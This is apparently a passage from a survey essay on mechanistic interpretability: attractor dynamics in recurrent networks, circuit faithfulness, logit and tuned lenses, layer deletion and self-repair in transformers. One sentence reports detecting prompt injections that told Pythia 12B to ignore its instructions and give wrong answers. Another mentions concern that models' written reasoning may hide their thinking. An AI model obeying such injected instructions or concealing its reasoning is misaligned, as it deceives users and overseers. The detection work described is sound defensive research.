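Here h(t) is the network's state and x(t) is the current input. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a procedure for finding the states that organise such a network's behaviour:

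1. Hold the input constant, so that the next state depends only on the current one.
2. Starting from many states that the network visits during its task, adjust each one to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖², half the squared distance between a state and its successor. A state where q is zero is a fixed point. A minimum where q is small but not zero is a slow point, near which the state lingers.
3. Compute the Jacobian J at each of these points. A small displacement d from a fixed point becomes approximately J·d after one step and Jⁿ·d after n steps.

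Because the same map applies at every step, one matrix describes how a small displacement changes over many steps. In ten steps, the displacement shrinks to about a thousandth of its size along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 and grows 2.6-fold along one with an eigenvalue of 1.1.

The smallest useful example has a single unit that feeds back into itself:

x → tanh(w·x)

The tanh function maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. If w is 2, the fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. The slope of the map at 0 is 2, so nearby states move away from 0. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so each step removes roughly five-sixths of a small displacement. The unit can therefore store one bit. If its state is 0.96, it returns there after any push that leaves it above 0, while a push below 0 flips the bit. If w is 0.9, the only fixed point is 0, and the unit loses whatever it stored.

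Both versions have the same wiring diagram, with one unit connected to itself. They differ in the weight w, but a researcher has to solve x = tanh(w·x) to learn that the unit switches from forgetting to remembering at w = 1. In this small case, the dynamical description contains more than the circuit diagram, even though it introduces no new cause.

Sussillo and Barak applied the procedure to a larger memory task. A trained network received occasional positive or negative pulses on three channels and had to report the sign of the latest pulse on each. The network had a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible combinations of signs. Saddles lay between these points. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts states from most directions but repels them along one or a few. The saddles guide the state from one memory to another when a pulse arrives, and their unstable directions indicate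 where and how strongly a pulse has to push the state to change the memory.

The same approach works on language. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. They found a line of approximate fixed points. A state displaced away from the line returns to it, but one displaced along it stays almost where it is. Positive words push the state one way along the line and negative words push it the other way, so its position serves as a running total. In the linear approximation, the total after n words is

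position ≈ Σ λ^(n−t) · s(t)

where s(t) is how far word t pushes the state along the line, and λ is the eigenvalue in that direction. If λ is 0.99, a word that comes a hundred words before the end keeps 37% of its effect. If λ is 0.9, it keeps almost none.

When λ is close to 1, the formula predicts that rearranging the words should change the total little. A disturbance along the line should alter the verdict many words later, while one of the same size in another direction should soon disappear. These predictions would be hard to derive from a list of units, because the line can run at any angle to the units' axes and every unit may carry a small part of the total. The formula needs an extra term for negation, since it scores "not good" by adding the pushes from "not" and "good". Explaining why λ is close to 1 would also require going back to the weights.

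Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism, a line attractor, in several recurrent architectures, including some with different internal gates. Ross's neurons similarly share a firing pattern despite having different channels.

In an ordinary transformer, we can't calculate the effect of n layers by raising one layer's Jacobian J to the nth power, so measuring six layers doesn't tell us what the next six will do.

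### Circuits under the same standard

Circuits also leave things out, and faithfulness, the usual measure of their quality, can hide this. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means it performs no better than a baseline with all components ablated. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a high score implies a single mechanism. Using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they gave a standard circuit-finding method an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box.

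| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the method returned one circuit for the mixture, and it scored at least as well as the separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. The method averages each connection's importance over all prompts, so it cannot return two circuits.

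The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred to the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits shrank steadily as the positions moved apart. This gradual change is awkward to describe as a set of separate circuits, but it doesn't by itself favour a dynamical account. A trajectory or Jacobian averaged over the same prompts would also hide the differences. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits, and the same precaution would make sense for dynamical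 measurements.

Attribution graphs avoid averaging over prompts by tracing one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for language models that replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. It adds an error node wherever the substitute fails to reproduce the original output, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Freezing makes the influence of one feature on another linear and easy to calculate, but the graph then doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. It also leaves the error nodes unexplained, even though they can influence the answer.

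These omissions matter particularly for error correction. If removing one head causes a later head to attend to a different token and supply the missing information, a graph with frozen attention cannot represent that response. It also cannot represent a change in normalisation that strengthens the remaining components. A researcher can still discover both effects by intervening on the real model, so this limit applies to one kind of circuit description and not necessarily to a list of components.

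*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a circuit's success depends on the test. The researchers built circuits of features for image-recognition transformers, including error terms as nodes and averaging each feature's activity over all patches of the image. For one model, the circuits' faithfulness was 94.1%, against 30.2% for circuits of randomly chosen features. Faithfulness here reflects only the model's final output, so the researchers also removed circuit nodes in one layer and measured how much the activity of circuit nodes in later layers fell. The second score was 54.5%, against 35.6% for random circuits. The two scores measure different things, but the much smaller margin on the second suggests that recovering the model's output is easier than recovering the steps that produced it.

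Some of the largest research groups have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team earlier aimed to fully understand a network by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now prioritizes work that is likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour by current models and is concerned that a model's written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking. It is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). With both teams working on other goals, a complete list of components is less likely to make other descriptions unnecessary soon, though neither decision is evidence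 for dynamical descriptions.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) is more hopeful about components, arguing that a network's own neurons and circuits are mostly understandable and that earlier tools made them look tangled. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responds in the same article that a complete picture will still be hard to guarantee, because a neuron may do something different in combination with others. Similarly, a researcher who perfectly understands the unit in the one-unit memory still has to work out what happens when its output returns as its input.

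### Four tests for the evidence

The philosophical dispute and the recurrent networks suggest four questions for judging whether a dynamical description of a transformer is informative or only renames a circuit.

1. **Does the description predict a result before anyone measures it?** This guards against circularity. A researcher might measure how strongly two consecutive runs of layers shrink small disturbances, and then predict how much of a new disturbance will survive both. Labelling a region a basin after watching states recover there would not count. Nor would running the model on the new disturbance and reporting the outcome, because that uses the whole network and not the description.

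2. **Does it pick a better intervention?** Kaplan and Craver's barometer-style worry is that a description can predict an outcome without identifying anything that controls it. A dynamical account should therefore indicate where to push the state, in which direction and how hard, and its choice should work better than one made without it. In Sussillo and Barak's memory network, the saddles provide exactly this information. In a language model, a natural place to look for it is steering, which changes behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream.

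3. **Does it beat a simpler rival, including a component-level one?** The recovery of an output may need no explanation beyond dilution, or a few heads may produce all of it. The comparison should be fair in both directions. If a dynamical account uses thousands of measured Jacobians, its rival should not be a circuit found with a handful of ablations, and a circuit should not win merely because it includes most of the model.

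4. **Is the effect absent from untrained networks or random baselines?** Skip connections and normalisation already make states change gradually and lose some disturbances, whatever the weights. In Farid's comparison of two versions of GPT-2, for example, only the untrained one drew tokens together. An effect that appears equally in an untrained network can still be real, but it cannot explain what training added. For a claim about special regions or directions, the appropriate baseline is a random state or direction of matching size.

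An account can pass one test without passing the others, as self-repair in GPT-2 small shows. The dynamical account, that later layers bring the state back towards its usual path, fits the data but doesn't indicate which further intervention would stop the recovery. The circuit account does, because it identifies eight backup heads to remove, so it does better on the second and third tests. A dynamical account could still add something by predicting how much of an untried disturbance the model will correct, especially if the correction comes from many small responses that no short list of heads captures.

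## How the prediction is refined from layer to layer

Iterative refinement is the view that successive layers improve one running estimate instead of each computing something new. This view suits a dynamical description because an estimate shared by many layers does not belong to any one component. Layers provide feedback if they respond to an error in the state they receive, but the estimate can also improve without correction if each layer only adds useful evidence, whatever the current estimate is.

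### From image networks to language models

The idea comes from residual networks, image classifiers introduced in 2015 whose layers add their output to their input through skip connections, as transformer layers do. Removing a layer from a residual network usually did little harm, and so did many ways of shuffling its layers. Removing any layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections, however, raised its error to about 90% on a ten-category task, which is no better than chance. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) pointed out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that these results do not fit the then-common assumption that each layer of a deep network builds a more abstract description of the image from the one below.

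"Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation" proposes that neighbouring layers form groups, and that all the layers in a group estimate the same features. The first layer makes a rough estimate and the others improve it. If a(k) is a feature's value after layer k, and A is the value it is heading towards, then the error a(k) − A should average zero over many images, and its spread should shrink as k grows. In a 50-layer network tested on 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups, and the spread fell with depth within each group.

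The shrinking spread is weak evidence of correction because nobody knows A independently. If the group's own final output is used in place of A, a random walk would pass the same test. After k of n independent steps, a random walk is typically about √(n − k) steps from its endpoint, a distance that shrinks as k grows.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tied refinement to the task instead. Let L(h) be the loss, or prediction error, that would result if the final classifier read the state h directly. When the updates are small,

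L(h_final) ≈ L(h_start) + Σ f_l(h_l) · ∇L(h_l)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A layer refines the prediction if its term in the sum is negative, meaning that its update points partly down the gradient. In four image networks, the cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block of layers, most strongly for the later blocks, which also made smaller changes. The first blocks made large changes in two of the networks, and removing them there was disastrous. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mainly build new representations and later ones refine them.

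Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, so at most a twentieth of an update's length lies along the gradient. But random vectors with as many entries as the updates rarely have a cosine as large as 0.0006, so training has aligned the updates with the task.

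This alignment does not establish feedback. A layer that always adds the same update towards the right token also moves the state down the gradient. Feedback would require a layer to make larger updates when the state is further from predicting the right token, and a cosine doesn't measure the size of an update.

### Reading a prediction at every layer

To follow a prediction through the model, researchers need a way to read it before the last layer. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after any layer (nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*):

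logit lens at layer l = W_U · Norm(h(l))

Decoding an intermediate layer's state with the unembedding matrix W_U gives the output that the model would produce if all later updates were zero. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the top token often went from nonsense to a word of roughly the right kind and then to a better guess. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones.

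Some predictions appeared suddenly. When a text repeated a phrase about plasma, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last layers. Induction heads copy repeated text in this way, and a single late contribution from such a head would explain the jump better than gradual refinement would.

*interpreting GPT* also gives a reason why predictions might change smoothly without any error correction. Training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights. If an update's size is proportional to its layer's weights, one layer making a change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1, while ten layers each making a change of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. Training therefore favours spreading a computation over many layers.

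The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a prediction in the same way as the last layer, which can be badly wrong. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. For most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

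Their tuned lens adds a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer:

tuned lens at layer l = W_U · Norm(A_l · h(l) + b_l)

They trained A_l and b_l to make the lens's output match the model's final output, leaving the model unchanged. To check that the lens relies on information the model uses, they found the directions that most affected the lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each one from the model's state. Directions that had larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

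The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so its curve shows how well a simple function can predict that output from each state. These predictions improve as attention brings in more of the context, even if the model never represented the earlier ones as guesses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these common-word predictions had changed by the last layer. But any predictor with almost no context does best by choosing a common word, so the replaced predictions need not be errors that later layers detected.

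The sequence of predictions can still carry useful information. Belrose and colleagues used it to detect prompt injections that told Pythia 12B to ignore other instructions and print a wrong answer. Their detector was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured how far a single middle-layer state lay from normal ones, did at least as well on eight of the nine, so following the prediction through the layers had little advantage in this application.

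### Votes and corrections

Feedback and accumulation can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose x is the margin between the logits of the right token and its nearest rival, and it starts at 0. In a voting network, four layers add 8, 4, 2 and 1, whatever x is. In a correcting network, each layer moves x halfway to 16:

x → x + (16 − x)/2

Both networks give 8, 12, 14 and 15. No lens applied to the undisturbed run can distinguish them. Now subtract 8 from x after the second layer:

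| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either network, undisturbed | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Voting network, disturbed | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Correcting network, disturbed | 8 | 4 | 10 | 13 |

The disturbance is still 8 at the end of the voting network, but it has shrunk to 2 in the correcting network because the third layer added 6 instead of its usual 2 and the fourth added 3 instead of 1. These changed updates are the evidence of feedback. A frozen run holds later components at their saved outputs, which makes any model behave like the voting network. Comparing it with a normal disturbed run therefore shows how much the later layers responded.

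Heads and MLPs could implement either voting or correction, so feedback is compatible with a circuit description. A voting layer may respond to the prompt in complicated ways, as long as its contribution doesn't depend on the running total. In a correcting network, however, a list of each layer's usual contributions would wrongly predict what happens after a disturbance.

Removing a layer is a less informative test. Without its second layer, the voting network ends with a margin of 11 and the correcting network with 14. Both margins are positive, so both networks still predict the right token. Swapping the second and third layers changes neither final margin, because the order of addition doesn't matter in the voting network and the correcting network's layers are identical.

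### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the highest-scoring token is right. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, while the middle layers were very robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

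From these results and others, they proposed that models work in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join pieces of words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out what tokens mean in context | Classifiers distinguish senses of words such as "bank" best in the middle layers, while the logit lens still shows high uncertainty |
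| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the logits of particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower particular logits become more common, and MLP outputs grow |

Lad and colleagues contrast iterative refinement, in which overlapping computations gradually improve the prediction, with a strong circuit hypothesis, in which specialised components form distinct pathways. They consider it unclear how the two fit together, but their own stages combine them, since specialised neurons produce the gradual change in the later layers. They trained classifiers to predict from these neurons' activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used groups of logit-raising neurons did better than those that used any single one. They suggest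 that the residual stream lets training build many shallow sub-networks that contribute in parallel, so losing one does little damage.

The deletion and swapping results are compatible with that voting explanation, but they would also fit a correcting network, because top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how much of the margin the model lost. The robustness also depends on the task. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that performance on mathematical tasks was much more fragile in earlier layer-removal studies.

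In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) call iterative refinement and the circuit hypothesis "non-competing". They studied six transformers for tabular data, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. Removing an early layer usually did the most damage, and removing a middle or late one did little. After a middle or late layer was removed, predictions read from the following layers often got worse and then recovered, which the researchers interpret as self-repair. However, the remaining layers' contributions could also restore accuracy without replacing what the removed layer contributed, so the recovery supports refinement more clearly than feedback.

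These models were considerably more sensitive to swapping layers than language models were. Simple voting doesn't predict this, because a sum is the same in any order, and neither does repeating one correcting rule. At least some layers must depend on specific results from earlier layers, as the second head of an induction circuit does. Balef and colleagues are right that refinement and specialised circuits can coexist, but their experiments don't show whether the refinement involves feedback.

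### How independent the late layers are

Csordás and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They gave Llama 3.1 70B ten maths word problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much each later layer's update changed. If u is a later layer's normal update and u′ is its update after the skip, their measure is

‖u′ − u‖ / ‖u‖

In the four-layer example, skipping the second layer gives 0 for both later layers of the voting network and 1 for both later layers of the correcting network.

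Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama often changed the updates of later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect over all tokens and problems. Yet the late layers affected the model's output as much as earlier ones. Skipping them also had little effect on the predictions for later tokens, so they were not computing results for use at those tokens. The logit lens showed the output distribution approaching its final form from about the middle of the model onwards. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the current prediction, through computations that are important but largely independent.

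This is the strongest evidence for accumulation among these studies, because it examines how layers respond and not just the shape of a curve. But it does not exclude weak feedback spread over many layers. If each of forty layers removes 5% of any error, together they remove 87% of it (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). Yet skipping one of them changes each later update by only about 5%, which would look like near-independence. Following the disturbance to the last layer could reveal such feedback, as could comparing skips at different depths. With weak feedback, losing an update early in the second half should affect the output less than losing an equally large and relevant one near the end, because more layers remain to make up for it.

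Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems take more layers, as they might in a system that settles on an answer. The depth at which layers influenced later tokens did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. However, Gupta and colleagues found that function words such as "the" become the tuned lens's top prediction at earlier layers than nouns and verbs do. Voting can account for both results, because an easy token takes the lead after fewer votes while the remaining layers contribute as usual.

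When Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between the states of a small and a large Qwen 2.5 model, layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, asked what these extra layers achieve. They compared three possibilities:

- **Composition:** each layer builds a new level of abstraction.
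- **Smooth dynamics:** the layers approximate a continuous path, and more layers mean smaller time steps.
- **Averaging:** many layers make similar estimates with independent errors, which partly cancel.

In Pythia models, the middle layers each rotated the state by a similar small angle, which was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers in the model. This counts against composition for most layers. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path each update would resemble the one before.

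Averaging also predicts how the loss falls with depth. If each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors add up to about √ℓ · (1/ℓ) = 1/√ℓ. Near the best possible output, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss should fall as 1/ℓ. In a well-trained network that follows a smooth path, each layer's error should be of size 1/ℓ², which by the same reasoning gives an excess loss that falls as 1/ℓ³. Using about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to 1 than to 3.

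Liu and colleagues then trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network used the same weights in every layer, the exponent approached 3 after enough training. When it used independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the small network's updates resembled those of the language models. An exponent near 1 does not by itself rule out smooth dynamics, because networks imitating smooth dynamics also gave values near 1 before their training had converged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same scaling, and that groups of layers may have distinct functions, with averaging inside each group.

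The evidence favours accumulation over a smooth path, but it is less decisive about feedback. If later layers also removed a fixed share of the errors made at each relative depth, the remaining independent errors would still have a sum proportional to 1/√ℓ. The loss would therefore still fall as 1/ℓ, but from a lower starting level.

### Wrong answers that late layers reverse

The most suggestive case for correction is a model that favours the wrong answer partway through its layers and still gives the right one. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) looked for this using 278 pairs of short texts that differ in one element, such as a negation, that reverses the correct answer. At each layer, Deng used the logit lens to measure the margin between the two candidate answers, then subtracted one text's margin from the other's to cancel any general preference for one of the words. If this difference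 has the opposite sign from its final value anywhere between 25% and 90% of the model's depth, its largest magnitude with that opposite sign is the "wrong-dip".

The logit lens can exaggerate these dips. Deng also moved middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model then produced. In Llama-3-8B, the dip was 0.72 by the lens but only 0.023 by this causal test. In Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters, the causal dips were clearly larger after instruction tuning than before. In Llama-3-8B, they were slightly smaller after tuning.

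To see whether late layers reverse the wrong preference, Deng weakened the updates of the last 15% of layers, in the extreme case to zero. Even then, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the negation pairs fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. The failures were concentrated where the intact model had shown large dips:

| Model and task | Answers that flipped, largest third of dips | Answers that flipped, smallest third |
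|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, negation | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, who did what to whom | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

The dip also predicted which answers would fail when Deng compressed or removed late layers. It did not predict failures from quantization, which stores the weights throughout the model less precisely. The size of the final margin predicted those failures better. Deng's measurements therefore indicate which kind of damage is likely to make an answer fail. The evidence comes mostly from two families of short, controlled tasks.

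Deng calls the reversal a "late rescue", but voting explains it equally well. If the early layers contribute −4 to the margin and the late ones +10, the final margin is +6, whether or not the late layers detect the mistake. Without the late layers, it stays at −4. Among answers with the same final margin, those with deeper dips must also receive larger late contributions, because the contributions add up to that margin. To establish feedback, an experimenter would have to shift the middle state further towards the wrong answer and find that the late layers then contribute more towards the right one.

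Gupta and colleagues did replace middle states, though for a different purpose. While Pythia 6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they overwrote the state at the answer position with one from a sentiment task. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer.

The rest of the multiple-choice prompt remained intact and later heads could still read it, so they could have added the letters as candidates regardless of the state at the answer position. The early recovery therefore may not be a return to the normal path, even though it resembles one. The experiment also recorded only which task the answer belonged to, so a recovered letter could still be the wrong one. Comparing the later layers' updates with and without the replacement would show whether they counteracted the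 foreign state or just added enough support for the letters to outweigh it.

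## How later layers compensate for a removed component

Researchers have to disturb the model to distinguish feedback from accumulation, and they have most often done this by removing a component. Later components then often change what they add, an effect called self-repair.

### One repair in two vocabularies

Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads in the "Mary and John" task by removing the main name-copying heads and selecting the eight heads that then had the largest direct effect on the logits. In the intact model, four of these behave much like the main heads, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

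Gong and colleagues found that when the main heads stop contributing, the backups' direct contribution to the margin between the names rises from 0.57 to 1.68. It rises in steps as experimenters remove more of the main heads. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run lowers the margin by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 that the backups added, which suggests that other components compensate for part of the loss when the backups cannot respond.

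The circuit description identifies the heads that do most of the compensating, but by itself it doesn't explain what makes them copy more or predict how much more. Rushing and Nanda found that when they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally read, the backup heads copied names too. Both groups may respond to the same signal, which the main heads usually remove before it reaches the backup heads.

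The dynamical description, in which later layers undo most of a displacement, covers the contributions that a list of eight heads misses, but it does not specify which components respond or what they respond to. Gong and colleagues showed that this omission matters. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the main name-copying heads in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal moved the model's output. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew after each removal. A backup head outranked a non-backup head 94% of the time after removal of the name-copying heads, but only 40% of the time after removal of the matched sets, where chance would give 50%. The response therefore depends on which heads are removed as well as on the size of the displacement. Unlike a basin drawn around the normal state, a Jacobian can represent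 this dependence because it gives a separate response for each direction.

### What the measure of self-repair includes

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as a difference between two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. Δlogit − ΔDE is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLPs, plus a remainder from the final normalisation.

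The last part can be large even when no head or neuron responds. If only the normalisation can react, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the factors by which the model divides the residual stream before and after the ablation. They are proportional to the stream's length. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head had a direct effect of 0.5, and the stream becomes slightly shorter without it, so that S/S′ is 1.02. Then Δlogit is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, and self-repair is −0.21 + 0.50 = 0.29. A 2% change in length hides more than half of the head's contribution. This is dilution in reverse, since everything left in a shorter stream counts for more.

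Self-repair can also be negative. If a head has a positive direct effect and removing it reduces performance by more than that effect, later components that depended on it perform worse without it. The formula gives only the net result of repair and damage.

### The first measurements

The two studies that established self-repair as a general phenomenon date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now old.

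McGrath and colleagues applied resample ablation to one layer at a time in a 32-layer Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the leading token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

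At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, and their effect was fairly regular. When layer 23 was ablated, a linear fit on its direct effect explained 92% of the variation in later compensation, almost all of which came from MLPs.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Chinchilla compensates for removed components even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work without them.

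Rushing and Nanda extended earlier work on whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair for many late heads in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Self-repair for the same head could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

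Researchers have identified two mechanisms by which later layers compensate for a removed attention head. One is the final normalisation, which by a rough estimate offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, for heads in many layers. The other, "anti-erasure", occurs when later neurons that normally oppose the head stop doing so once it is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, whose last MLP has 11,008 neurons, the strongest such neuron in that MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

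But the important neurons varied with the text. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism.

### A response that is always on

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that conclusion, using newer models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

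Deleting the core would give only one data point. The researchers instead set its activation at chosen points between its values on the two partner statements. On their scale, λ = 1 is the intact model, λ = 0 is the neutral midpoint, and λ = −1 gives the core the value that belongs to the opposite verdict. At each setting, they measured how much every later unit supported the correct verdict, and fitted a line:

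E(λ) = own + γ · λ

The slope γ shows how strongly the unit responds to the core. Intermediate settings matter because deletion can't distinguish a unit that responds in proportion from one that switches on after a failure. Here are two invented units, the first with own = 1 and γ = −3:

| Core's signal | λ | Proportional unit | Unit that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Halved | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
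| Absent | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversed | −1 | 4 | 3 |

Both units contribute 3 more when the signal disappears. They differ when it is only halved.

The real units behaved like the proportional one. Of 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted responses at intermediate settings with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The size of a unit's slope correlated at 0.73 with how closely its input weights align with the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream. The weights therefore help predict which units will respond most, but not whether they will oppose or reinforce the core. The evidence covers one task at one token position, and the researchers chose units that visibly promote or suppress words related to truth. The response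 also levels off when they push the core beyond full reversal.

In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. This fits the gradual increase that Gong and colleagues measured. It also fits the fact that the backups, as a group, were already partly active before any removal, with a contribution of 0.57.

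Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Different interventions may account for much of the gap, because removing an output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, while replacing it with the opposite value doesn't necessarily do so.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an existing coupling and not "a dynamic, reactive process". Their data are evidence against units that stay idle until something breaks, but not against feedback, which can follow a fixed rule. In the correcting network from the previous section, each layer moves the margin x halfway to 16, so its update falls by 0.5 whenever x rises by 1. This negative slope also exists before any disturbance.

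Unlike an error corrector, a counterweight opposes the core's signal whether that signal is true or false. With γ = −3, the unit in the table offsets part of a false signal but also weakens a true one. It reduces the effect of damage by reducing the core's influence in general.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Compensation might still be a side effect of ablation, which puts a model into states it never reaches on its own. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked for opposition between layers in undisturbed models and found it in five of seven families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). They compared the directions of all layers' updates over about 100,000 tokens. Updates from neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Those from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular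 or slightly aligned.

If two neighbouring updates have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first. This share is modest but well above chance, since the cosine between random vectors with 4,096 entries typically has a magnitude of only about 0.016. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it cannot explain GPT-2 small's backup heads.

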